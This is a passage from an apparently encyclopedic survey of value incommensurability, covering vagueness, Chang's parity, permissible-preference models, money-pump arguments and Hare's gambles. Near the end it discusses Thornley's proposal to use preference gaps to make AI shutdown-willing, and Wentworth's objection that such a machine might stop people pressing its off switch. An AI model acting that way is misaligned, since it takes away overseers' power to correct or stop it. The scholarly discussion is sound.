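Herlitz and Andersson (2018) tried to repair the principle by weakening its conclusion to say that Y is definitely *at least as good* as X. The weaker principle avoids the counterexamples of the company car and Elson's holidays, and it still rules out hard incommensurateness. Suppose a career slightly worse than K is also a borderline case and is better than H. By the weaker principle, it is definitely at least as good as M. Since K is better still, K is definitely better than M, which again contradicts K's being a borderline case. But Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle once the original has failed, and *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* concludes that without a better argument for the principle, the debate seems to end in a stalemate.

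If the principle is false, vagueness and hard incommensurateness can coexist. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that already allows several kinds of incommensurateness. Broome now claims only that the principle may hold in ordinary cases, and gives some support for his view.

Broome also observes that as the lawyer's pay rises through the middle of the range, the legal career seems to compare gradually better with M. Vagueness explains this, because each rise puts the career above M on more sharpenings. If the middle of the range were a zone of hard incommensurateness, every career in it would stand in exactly the same relation to M, whatever it paid. Broome admits that this evidence isn't conclusive either, since the gradual improvement could have another cause.

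The simplest case for vagueness doesn't rely on the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these comparisons. Since we have to accept vague words anyway, he places the burden of proof on believers in hard incommensurateness to show that we need anything more. This argument would not persuade someone who thinks the vagueness account is wrong about an important feature of hard choices.

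### Chang's objection to vagueness

Chang thinks it does. Her essay in the same collection compares the choice between two careers with the question of whether the actor Jason Statham is bald. If he is a borderline case, we can simply decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to be settled. But someone torn between banking and interior design who decides to call banking the better career still has to work out how the two compare. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder" and argues that vagueness can't account for it.

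Defenders of vagueness have suggested that people are merely anxious about important decisions, or aware that others would decide differently. Chang answers with a trivial case, in which a primary school teacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. She could declare Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's without any anxiety, but this wouldn't settle how the paintings compare in beauty. Another suggestion is that vagueness behaves differently in questions of value. Chang replies that if making the vague word precise never answers the question, vagueness no longer explains anything.

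The contrast may be less sharp than she thinks. A law can set adulthood at 18, which settles how officials use the word "adult", but people still argue about whether 17-year-olds should vote. Similarly, someone can accept a new definition of "better career" and still wonder whether to let it guide her life. A defender of vagueness could say that the question stays open because we care about the word's purpose, and no way of making the word precise serves that purpose best. This reply works less well for the finger paintings, where nothing depends on the answer.

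Chang and Broome also disagree about changes of mind. Suppose someone turns down L+ for M and later gives up M for L. She ends up with a worse career than L+, which she could have had. On every sharpening, either L+ was better than M or M was better than L, so Broome concludes that at least one of her choices was wrong, even if it is indefinite which. Chang thinks neither choice need be wrong. In her view, hard choices leave people free to change direction, even if they sometimes end up worse off, and an account that treats this as a mistake misdescribes hard choices.

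If the comparison is vague, M would have a number on each sharpening, but no one sharpening would be the correct one. M scores higher than L+ on one sharpening and lower than L on another, so we would need a set of utility functions to represent them all. M would have no true number for anyone to discover. But if the philosopher Timothy Williamson is right that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, "better career" would have a single correct ranking, and Broome's reply would become a version of the appeal to ignorance.

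### What the word "better" allows

Dorr and colleagues argue that gaps are impossible because of how comparative words work. They defend a principle they call Comparability, which covers every adjective with a comparative form. For "beautiful", it means that if we can assess two things for beauty, one must be at least as beautiful as the other. We can assess a thing for beauty, in their sense, if it is at least as beautiful as itself. This condition excludes absurd questions, such as whether the number five is bluer than the sky, because five isn't as blue as anything, even itself.

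Their evidence is that speakers find certain inferences obvious. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. If gaps were possible, this would be a bad inference, since the papers might be incommensurate. In Raz's example, L would not be as good as M, and M would not be as good as L, which sounds like a contradiction. The same inference seems valid for "beautiful", "interesting" and other words that combine several standards. But nobody makes it for relations that do have gaps. If a carburettor is not part of a computer, we don't conclude that the computer is part of the carburettor.

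Someone who believes in gaps might answer that we use such comparisons only when we take the items to be comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting comparisons into "if" clauses, which usually preserve hidden assumptions. "Even if Sue stops smoking" still assumes that Sue smokes. But "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's" doesn't seem to assume that the papers are comparable, and it sounds natural even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate.

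Believers in gaps could also say that ordinary speakers are mistaken. But the small improvement argument relies on transitivity, and much of the evidence for transitivity also comes from ordinary speakers' reactions. For example, it sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. Anyone who trusts this reaction has to explain why we should distrust the one that counts against gaps.

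Some phrases seem to violate Comparability. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, in which case neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that "more edifying and entertaining" expresses two comparisons. A critic could suspect that "better career" also combines several comparisons, of pay, fulfilment and so on. But if a better career had to be at least as good in every respect, a brilliant career with slightly long hours would not be better than a miserable one with short hours. People who call one career better overall evidently weigh these respects together, and the dispute is about whether the weighing always has a result.

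Another of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This would refute the small improvement argument directly whenever the standard for a good career falls between L and L+, so that L+ is good and L isn't. If M is good, it is better than L, and the first premise is false. If M isn't good, L+ is better than M, and the third premise is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to the arguments that rest on this principle. A believer in gaps has to reject the principle, and can say that M might meet the standard in its own way without being better than a legal career that just falls short.

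Even if Comparability is true of English, we could define a relation that allows gaps. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge that logicians already use "at least as strong as" this way for statements, but Dorr and colleagues don't count it as a genuine comparative. A philosopher who thinks our reasons for choosing between L and M have gaps could describe those reasons with a term she defines herself. She would have to stop saying that neither career is "as good as" the other, but she could keep her view about what there is reason to do. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl extend their conclusions to preference, degrees of belief and choice, and argue that the controversial results are less implausible than they first appear.

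If Dorr and colleagues are right, any finite list of careers has a complete ranking, and we can number the careers from worst to best. The numbers would have no unit, since Comparability concerns only order. They also think that apparent gaps in the ranking are borderline cases of vague words. The person in Raz's example could then be sure that M has a place in the ranking, but she could not find out whether it comes above L+ or below L.

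## Chang's fourth relation: options on a par

Raz took the small improvement argument to show that L and M are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies that this follows only if better, worse and equally good are the only ways two careers can compare. She argues that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

A fourth relation is contradictory if "comparable" means "better, worse or equally good", but Chang thinks the ordinary idea of comparability is more open than that. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang imagines a community whose members recognise only two relations, better and worse. A visitor tells a local fisherman that the two fish they have caught are equally good. He replies that the fish can't be compared if neither is better. We naturally think he has overlooked a relation, not that he uses "comparable"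 in his own way. If so, "comparable" doesn't simply mean standing in one of his two relations, and it needn't mean standing in one of our three. This leaves room for a fourth relation but doesn't show that any options stand in it.

### One dollar at a time

Chang argues for parity by elimination. She tries to show that in some pairs of options, neither is better and the two aren't equally good, that some of these pairs are still comparable, and that vagueness doesn't explain why none of the three standard relations seems to hold.

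For the first step she has a version of the small improvement argument that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about particular careers. She imagines a line of legal careers that differ only in pay, rising in fifty-cent steps from one that is worse than M to one that is better. She assumes that a single dollar is too little to turn a career worse than M into one better than M. Some career in the line must then be neither better nor worse than M. It can't be exactly as good as M either, because then fifty cents more would make it better than M and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two careers are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption.

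Broome could answer that the assumption about the dollar appeals to us only because "better" is vague. In a later essay, Chang agrees with Klocksiem that the small improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, so she needs a separate argument against the vagueness explanation, which is the one about Jason Statham's hair and the finger paintings.

### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

The new part of Chang's case is the chaining argument, which has five steps. It assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. Talentlessi, Chang's invented bad artist, is now a sculptor.

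1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
2. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each differing from the last by a small change in one respect of creativity.
3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. Mozart is therefore comparable with Michelangelo.
5. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth one must.

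Step 3 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. If two items are very different in kind but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. This is hard to deny at first sight. If a sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart, giving him a slightly better eye for proportion should hardly make the two incomparable. The argument doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the series would be unnecessary, because Talentlessi is comparable with both great artists.

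Chang admits that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh Ann's well-being against Bob's and can rank states of society only by the Pareto criterion. A state that gives Ann 10 and Bob 9 is then unranked against one that gives Ann 9 and Bob 10. Raise Ann's 9 to 10, and the second state becomes better than the first. Taking that one unit away turns a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against one another.

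Chang also considers a legal career whose salary rises in small steps from \$82,000 to \$515,600. At some point the lawyer may join the upper class, which introduces a new value, so the steps no longer differ in only one respect. She replies that her argument needs just one series without this problem.

The first exception is the more serious problem for Chang's argument. Someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will probably say that we can't balance musical against sculptural creativity once both are considerable. If the principle holds only where such balancing is possible, Chang has to show that it is possible here, which is close to what she set out to prove.

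Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, shows where the chaining argument might fail. Suppose career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. B is better than C in both respects, so we can compare them without weighing salary against environment. If we raise C's salary score one point at a time, C eventually becomes identical to A. When the score reaches 6, C pays more than B but still has a worse working environment. Comparing them now requires weighing salary against environment, and the two sides disagree about whether we can do that.

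A defender of Chang could start the series from a career that pays a little more than B but has a dreadful working environment. Most people would call it worse than B, even though it is better in one respect. Boot answers that if the difference in pay is a few cents, we ignore it rather than weigh it. If the difference is larger, Boot holds that small steps can lead from a pair where reason settles the choice to a pair where it doesn't. This second answer mostly restates the view of someone who believes in incomparability, but the principle alone gives that person no reason to abandon it.

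### Is the chain a sorites?

*Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) suggests that the chaining argument goes wrong in the same way as a sorites argument. Its example of a sorites starts from the premises that someone with £1 is not rich and that one more pound never makes a person rich who wasn't rich before. Together, these seem to imply that someone with a million pounds isn't rich.

Some arguments of this form are sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so a million is a natural number too. The same form fails for "rich" because "rich", unlike "natural number", is vague. Whether it works for "comparable with Mozart" therefore depends on whether that phrase is vague.

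Chang suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, because one man can be balder than another but two things can't be more or less comparable. She isn't sure this settles the matter, so she relies mainly on her argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson grants this for the sake of argument and replies that the vagueness could be elsewhere. Perhaps Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, and the borderline cases are middling sculptors between Michelangelo and Talentlessi. Chang's defence concerns Michelangelo, so it doesn't apply to these middling sculptors. If the boundary between comparable and incomparable is blurred, no single step from one sculptor to the next will seem to cross it, just as no single pound seems to make anyone rich.

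Elson adds that Chang's argument does no better if "comparable" is precise, because it then begs the question or persuades nobody. Someone who believes in incomparability and accepts an exact boundary between comparable and incomparable options already thinks that one small improvement crosses it.

The chaining argument therefore doesn't establish parity, but its failure isn't evidence against parity either. Chang intended it as the second step of her argument by elimination, and in 2002 she called that whole argument only half of the case for parity. The other half is an account of what parity is and how it can be useful in philosophy.

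### A difference that favours neither side

Chang describes parity in terms of the difference in value between two options. This difference may or may not favour one of them, and its size may or may not be zero. *Hard Choices* combines these features as follows.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | yes | yes |
| Equally good | no | no |
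| On a par | no | yes |

If two options are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. Chang thinks parity typically arises when options are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value. For example, an original but poorly developed student essay and a solid but unoriginal one could both deserve a B and be on a par, even though nobody would call them interchangeable.

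Parity also differs from equality. Nothing is on a par with itself, and parity is not transitive, since L+ may be on a par with M, and M with L, while L+ is better than L. An option can also be better than another in one respect and on a par with it in every other without being better overall, as may happen when a legal career pays better than a musical one but is otherwise on a par with it.

It is still hard to say what a difference with size but no direction would be. Two towns can be ten miles apart without either being further north, but this comparison fits only Chang's table, not the example that led her to it. If one town were moved slightly north, it would be further north than the other, whereas a slightly better-paid legal career is supposed to remain on a par with M.

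### Parfit's imprecise equality and Griffin's rough equality

Derek Parfit, who supervised Chang's early work on the subject, had a similar idea. He thought that if two pains are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, the longer one may be exactly twice as bad, but that five minutes of ecstasy couldn't be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. He thought things that differ this much in kind can be "imprecisely equally good". This means that neither is better, though some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. L and M fit this description, with L+ as the third thing.

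Chang agrees with Parfit that we can often say one thing is much better than another without a unit of measurement. She objects to his treating imprecise equality as a form of equality. An imprecisely better career is still better, but two imprecisely equal careers needn't be equally good, because equality is transitive and imprecise equality isn't. She thinks Parfit found a fourth relation, distinct from better, worse and equal, but called it a kind of equality.

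Parfit and Chang also disagree about whether very different things can be exactly equal in value. Parfit thought they could not. Chang imagines a coffee with whisky and a coffee with chocolate, and suggests that if enjoyment is crude enough, the slightest improvement to either drink might make it the more enjoyable one. The two would then have been equally enjoyable before the improvement, despite their different tastes.

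Parfit's definition is appealing because it uses only "better" and "worse", which everyone understands. But Chang points out that incomparable options also satisfy it, unless we add that the options are comparable. Any definition of parity in terms of the standard relations has to exclude incomparability somehow. Erik Carlson has proposed a formal definition of this kind, which would at least clarify the concept for people who doubt that parity exists. Chang doesn't think such a definition shows that parity is just a combination of the three standard relations.

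James Griffin wrote about "rough equality" in 1986, and also used small improvements to motivate it. Chang at first thought his view was much like hers, but now suspects that he had some kind of indeterminacy in mind. If she is right, rough equality is closer to Broome's view than to parity.

### When either preference is permissible

Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz explain parity in terms of the preferences a reasonable person may have. On their approach, one career is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two careers are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

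Rabinowicz's model compares options using the set of all permissible rankings. One ranking might put M first, then L+, then L, and another might put L+ first, then L, then M. Every permissible ranking places L+ above L, so L+ is better than L. M is above both in some rankings and below both in others, so it is on a par with each. The small improvement argument therefore holds without any mysterious differences in value, and "better" is transitive as long as each ranking is.

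These rankings look like Broome's sharpenings of the word "better", but they have a different meaning. Broome holds that M is definitely either better than L, worse than L or equally good, but that it is indefinite which of the three is true. For Rabinowicz, it is false that M is better than L, because nobody is required to prefer M.

Rabinowicz allows four attitudes to a pair of careers. A person can prefer L, prefer M, be indifferent, or have none of these three attitudes. Any combination of the four might be permissible, provided at least one of them is, so there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible relations.

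| Permissible attitudes | Combinations | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Only preferring L | 1 | L is better |
| Only preferring M | 1 | M is better |
| Only indifference | 1 | L and M are equally good |
| Only having none of these attitudes | 1 | L and M are incomparable |
| Preferring L and preferring M, with or without the others | 4 | L and M are on a par |
| Any other mixture | 7 | no everyday name |

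As Chang describes the account, parity also requires that indifference be permissible, which would leave two of the four combinations. In one example from the last row, a person may prefer L or be indifferent but may not prefer M. We might say that L is no worse than M, though ordinary language has no word for exactly this relation.

Chang calls this the most detailed model that makes room for parity. She has reservations because it defines value in terms of fitting attitudes, whereas one might think that a career is worth preferring because it is good.

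Johan Gustafsson objects that Rabinowicz's model treats value and preference differently without good reason. The small improvement argument was originally about preferences. If the pattern it describes among values is evidence for a fourth value relation, the same pattern in preferences should be evidence for a fourth kind of preference, which Rabinowicz's list doesn't contain. If the argument fails for preferences, it is unclear why we should accept it for values. Rabinowicz could reply that the pattern in preferences shows only that people sometimes have no attitude to a pair, which his list allows. But a critic may then ask why the pattern in values doesn't show mere incomparability. Chang avoids the objection by holding that preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent don't exhaust a chooser's attitudes either.

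### Committing, drifting and tossing a coin

The person in Raz's example still has to choose. Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons to guide her. Given reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the security of a legal career. Will-based reasons exist because a person has committed herself to something. When the given reasons for law and music are on a par, she can commit herself to the artistic fulfilment of a life in music. Chang thinks this commitment creates a further reason to choose music, and she may then have most reason to become a clarinettist. Someone else facing the same careers could commit to the security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer.

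Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can withdraw it a moment later if she finds she can no longer stand behind it. Given reasons limit what she can achieve by committing. She can't give herself most reason to murder someone, for example, and Chang thinks this limit is an advantage over theories on which all reasons come from the will.

She doesn't have to commit at all. She may simply drift into law because it is the easiest path or because it would please her parents, and Chang counts this as rational too. (Law schools, she remarks, are full of drifters.)

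But Chang denies that someone choosing between law and music may toss a coin. Tossing a coin treats the difference in value between the options as zero, which is right for equally good options but wrong for law and music. Chang makes a similar point about judging who is more creative. If Jack says Mozart and Jill says Michelangelo, they really disagree, and neither could properly have reached a verdict by tossing a coin. She makes an exception for emergencies in which someone must answer at once.

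Chang's ban on tossing a coin is hard to reconcile with her permission to drift. Someone who becomes a lawyer because the application form was shorter is no more responsive to the difference between the careers than someone who tossed a coin. Chang could reply that the drifter at least chooses law, whereas the other person leaves the choice to chance. But the person who tossed the coin still has to go along with the result, and she can do so because it is the path of least resistance.

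Raz thinks the chooser needs no extra reason. As Boot describes his view, we use reason to determine which options are eligible, and when two eligible options are incomparable, we choose between them by will. The choice is justified because the reasons against it don't defeat it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang discusses Raz's example of choosing between a pear and a banana. Raz holds that wanting the pear isn't a reason that helps determine how the two compare, but can make choosing it rational once they turn out to be incomparable. Chang objects that if the want matters, it should have counted from the start, and the pear would then have been better. If it doesn't matter, she argues, bringing it in later changes the question.

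Chang also rejects Sen's rule for maximal options, which holds that an option is justified whenever no alternative is better. If L and M are on a par, "L is not worse" is a result of comparing them. If they are incomparable, it is true only because the comparison failed, and Chang doesn't see how a failure could justify anything. A follower of Raz can answer that there are plenty of reasons for choosing either career, and that these reasons still hold even if we can't compare them with each other.

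Boot doubts that the disagreement about comparability makes much practical difference. Whether L and M are on a par or incomparable, the reasons the person starts with don't settle the choice, and her will does. Chang thinks the will supplies a new reason, while Raz thinks it selects among options that are already justified. Chang's view fits the experience of people who feel, after committing to a career or a marriage, that they have more reason to stay. Raz could explain some of this by what happens after the commitment. After five years in an orchestra, a musician has skills and friends that give her ordinary reasons not to leave.

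### Why two numbers cannot express parity

If $u(L)$ and $u(M)$ are real numbers, then $u(L) - u(M)$ is positive, negative or zero. A positive or negative difference favours one career, and a difference of zero has no size. The difference can't have size without direction, as Chang's parity requires, so no utility function can represent two options as on a par. This is true of ordinal as well as cardinal utilities, because even an ordinal utility function must rank one option higher or rank the two equally.

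In his version of the permissible-preference account, Gert suggests giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single one. The range covers the strengths of preference that it is permissible to have for that option. One option is better than another if its whole range lies above the other's, and the two are on a par if their ranges overlap. This works for the original three careers. If L has a range of 1 to 2, L+ has 3 to 4 and M has 1 to 4, then L+ is better than L, and M is on a par with both.

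The ranges fail when we add M+, the musical career with slightly better pay, which also caused trouble for Luce's threshold. L+ is better than L, so the bottom of L+'s range is above the top of L's. L+ is on a par with M, so the bottom of its range is no higher than the top of M's. M+ is better than M, so the bottom of its range is above the top of M's. Putting these together,

$$\text{top}(L) < \text{bottom}(L^+) \le \text{top}(M) < \text{bottom}(M^+).$$

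M+ must therefore be better than L, although a small rise in a musician's pay was not supposed to settle the comparison with law. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with parity. Rabinowicz's model avoids this problem because one permissible ranking can put both legal careers above both musical ones and another can do the reverse, while each ranks the better-paid career in a profession higher.

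Dropping completeness wouldn't satisfy Chang either. An incomplete ranking leaves L and M unranked, but it also leaves incomparable options unranked. If she is right that people should respond differently to parity and incomparability, the ranking omits something a chooser needs to know.

Once the person has committed to music, a utility function that gives M the highest number may fit everything she does. On Chang's view, it may also reflect what she now has most reason to choose. But she could not have used it to make that choice, because before she committed it was not true that M should get the highest number.

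## Whether rational agents must fill the gaps: money pumps and uncertain prospects

Before she commits to either profession, the person in Raz's example finds M incommensurate with both L and L+. If that view is reasonable, she should be able to act on it without harming herself. Defenders of completeness often argue that she can't, because a trader can lead someone with gaps in her preferences through a series of exchanges, none of which she objects to, until she pays for something she already had.

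### Two swaps and a fee

Suppose she has a contract for L+, which pays \$1,000 a year more than L, and a recruiter offers to exchange it for M. She doesn't think L+ is better than M, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers L for M, and since she doesn't think M is better than L, she may accept again. She now has a worse contract than L+. If the recruiter offers to return L+ for a fee of \$100, she will pay, because L+ is better than L even after the fee. She then has her original contract and \$100 less, and the recruiter can repeat the trades.

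Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson credits the two swaps to Chang. The oldest example, from 1955, concerns a job candidate whose preferences among three professorships form a circle. A dean lets him exchange each contract for one he likes better, for \$20 each time. After three exchanges, he has his original contract back and is \$60 poorer.

The candidate prefers every contract he pays for, so his preferences require him to pay if he considers each offer by itself, but nothing requires the career chooser to make either of her two swaps. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The recruiter's pump is non-forcing, and the recruiter can't rely on it to make money, because the career chooser is free to take the clarinet contract and keep it.

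She also lost money only because she treated each offer as if it were the last. Losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrational preferences, so a convincing money pump has to work on a person who knows all the offers in advance.

### Gustafsson's four offers

Suppose she knows the recruiter will offer M for L+ and afterwards L for M. Gustafsson argues that she must refuse M. Accepting both offers is irrational, since she could have kept L+, so at least one acceptance must be irrational. Accepting L isn't irrational, because L+ is gone by then and she has no preference between M and L, so accepting M must be. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does afterwards, so accepting M is irrational even if she would have kept it.

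This reasoning relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, not on options she has already given up.

Refusing M protects her from the two swaps, but Gustafsson devised another money pump that exploits this caution. She holds L+ and knows that the recruiter will make up to four offers and will stop as soon as she accepts one. Assume that differences of \$100 or \$200 never settle the comparison between law and music.

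| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L+ less \$100 | offer 2 |
| 2 | L+ less \$200 | offer 3 |
| 3 | M | offer 4 |
| 4 | M less \$100 | she keeps L+ |

She works backwards from the last offer.

- At offer 4 she has no preference between M less \$100 and L+, so she might end up with either.
- At offer 3 she can have M. If she refuses, she might get M less \$100, which is worse, or L+, which is no better. She has something to lose and nothing to gain, so she accepts M.
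- At offer 2 she therefore expects to get M if she refuses. She has no preference between M and L+ less \$200, so she might do either.
- At offer 1 she can have L+ less \$100. If she refuses, she might get L+ less \$200, which is worse, or M, which is no better. So she accepts.

She has paid \$100 for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. This pump is forcing, so the recruiter runs no risk. Someone who ranked M against L+, or thought them equally good, would have refused the first offer.

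Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. He thinks a rational person must be able to rank any two options when asked, but doesn't need to have an opinion about every pair in advance. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every answer.

The argument needs several assumptions besides separability. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against circular ones. One of these assumptions is that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample in which a person is undecided between two rankings, one with M above L+ above L and the other with L+ above L above M. Swapping L+ for M fits the first ranking and swapping M for L fits the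 second, but making both swaps fits neither. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice is irrational, she has no reason at any particular moment to stop. But remembering that she gave up L+ could give her a reason to refuse L. Gustafsson rules this out only by assuming separability.

The economist Mark Machina has a well-known example of a choice that seems to depend on the past. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although only the toss distinguishes the children. Gustafsson answers that fairness is part of the outcome, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. The career chooser might similarly say that "L after giving up L+" is a different outcome from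 L. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for her to distinguish them, since at that point she has no reason to care that she once had L+. This is a claim about what people may reasonably care about, and someone who rejects it can reject the pump.

### Standing by an earlier choice

Broome's work on intention suggests one reason for her not to make the second swap. He holds that deciding to do something doesn't create a reason to do it, but that rationality requires a person to carry out a decision unless she repudiates it. To take L after choosing M over L+, she would have to repudiate her choice of music. If she has discovered that she hates rehearsals, repudiating it may be right, and her loss is bad luck. If nothing has changed, we could blame her loss on fickleness instead of on the gap in her preferences. But she can easily escape the requirement by repudiating her decision a minute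 later, and if the decision gave her no reason to keep M, it is hard to say what she has done wrong.

Chang's will-based reasons give a stronger answer. If the person commits herself to music when she takes M, she may have most reason to keep it, so she will refuse L. Gustafsson considers a similar defence, in which a person who adopts a plan comes to prefer carrying it out. He objects that if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, her original preferences were at fault. Chang could reply that commitment doesn't correct a mistake, because the given reasons for law and music are still on a par afterwards. But this reply helps only people who commit themselves. On Chang's view, someone who drifts from L+ to M and then to L has done nothing irrational, even though she ends up worse off.

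### Remembering what she turned down

A person can avoid these losses without making any commitment or changing her preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she has swapped L+ for M, she will then refuse L because she has already turned down L+, which she likes more.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses. To do so, it would have to forbid some option B because she had turned down a better one, A, and leave her only with C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so everything she could still get would be worse than A. She would have foreseen this and taken A.

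A simpler rule would be to trade only for something she strictly prefers. That also stops her from swapping L+ for M and then M for L, but it can make her miss an improvement. If she holds L and knows that the recruiter will offer M for L and then L+ for M, she will refuse M under this rule and never get L+.

Thornley's policy also protects her against the four offers. If she reaches offer 4, she has turned down M, so she won't accept M less \$100 and will keep L+. Refusing M at offer 3 is therefore safe. At offer 2 she won't accept L+ less \$200, because she has turned down L+ less \$100. So if she refuses offer 1, she will end up with either M or L+. Neither is worse than L+ less \$100, and L+ is better, so her caution, which led her to pay before, is now a reason to refuse offer 1.

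Gustafsson objects to treating such a policy as a requirement of rationality. He argues that her only reason for not planning to take M less \$100 was that she could have had M. By offer 4 she can no longer have M, so he sees nothing irrational in taking M less \$100. He also holds that she must accept M at offer 3 even if she is certain that she would keep L+ at offer 4. This is hard to believe, because if she is certain of that, she takes no risk by refusing M. The policy can protect her without being a requirement of rationality, as long as she follows it and can rely on herself to do so.

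Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain theorems show that a sufficiently advanced machine will maximise expected utility, since otherwise it would do worse by its own standards. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, they no longer apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

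### Does the policy fill the gaps?

A critic can accept all this and reply that the policy gives the agent complete preferences in practice. Once the career chooser has given up L+ for M, she will always choose M over L, as if she preferred it. Her choices so far fit the utilities M = 3, L+ = 2 and L = 1.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that the gaps remain. Petersen studies a more general rule for choosing among plans, based on one from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent may follow any available plan unless it leads to something worse than another plan would give her now or would have given her earlier. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. At the outset, she may still choose any plan whose result isn't worse than another's. Petersen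 compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, had argued that gaps lead agents into choices that are worse by their own standards. In a comment on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that the rule fills all the gaps at the start, because the agent somehow picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps to make a machine willing to be shut down. If the machine happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, Wentworth expects it to stop anyone from pressing the switch, even though it might have picked a different plan at the start.

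In the career example, the critic is right about some of the chooser's behaviour. After giving up L+ for M she will refuse L, but the policy still lets her swap M back for L+. The numbers M = 3 and L+ = 2 wrongly imply that she would refuse this swap. Giving M and L+ the same number would allow it, but would also require her to give up M if the recruiter then offered L++, a still better-paid legal career. The policy lets her keep M. So no single utility function describes everything the policy allows her to do, although one may fit whatever she actually does.

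The policy does narrow her options as better offers come in. If she turns down L++ for M, she can't go back to L+ later. Petersen proves that if the options fall into groups, such as legal and musical careers, with every option comparable within a group and none comparable across groups, at least one option per group always remains open to her. But most people would say that a legal career with an extra ten million dollars a year is better than M. That career is also comparable with L, so L and M can't belong to separate groups. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Raz's example once the raises become large enough.

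### Hare's gambles

Gaps also cause trouble in a single choice with an uncertain outcome. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items, even if either one is slightly improved. Suppose the career chooser must pick one of two gambles on a fair coin. M+ is again M with slightly better pay.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | M | L |
| Improved | L+ | M+ |

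The obvious argument for the improved gamble is that it gives her the same chance of each profession, with better pay in both. It shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which career. Any utilities that respect her preference for better pay within a profession also favour it, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(L^+) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(M^+) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(L) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(M).$$

This holds even if she can't say how L compares with M. Under the general principle of stochastic dominance, a person should prefer a gamble that gives her better chances of outcomes she prefers. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends using this principle even when some outcomes are not comparable.

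The opposing argument is that she knows before the toss that, however the coin lands, she won't prefer what the improved gamble gives her to what the plain gamble would have given her. If it lands heads, the improved gamble gives her L+ and the plain one would have given her M, and she has no preference between them. If it lands tails, the improved gamble gives her M+ and the plain one would have given her L, and again she has no preference. Someone who saw how the coin had landed could therefore choose the plain gamble without making a mistake, so it is unclear why not knowing the result should oblige her to choose the improved one. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield defends a version of this view, on which the improved gamble has no advantage because it is certain not to lead to a better result.

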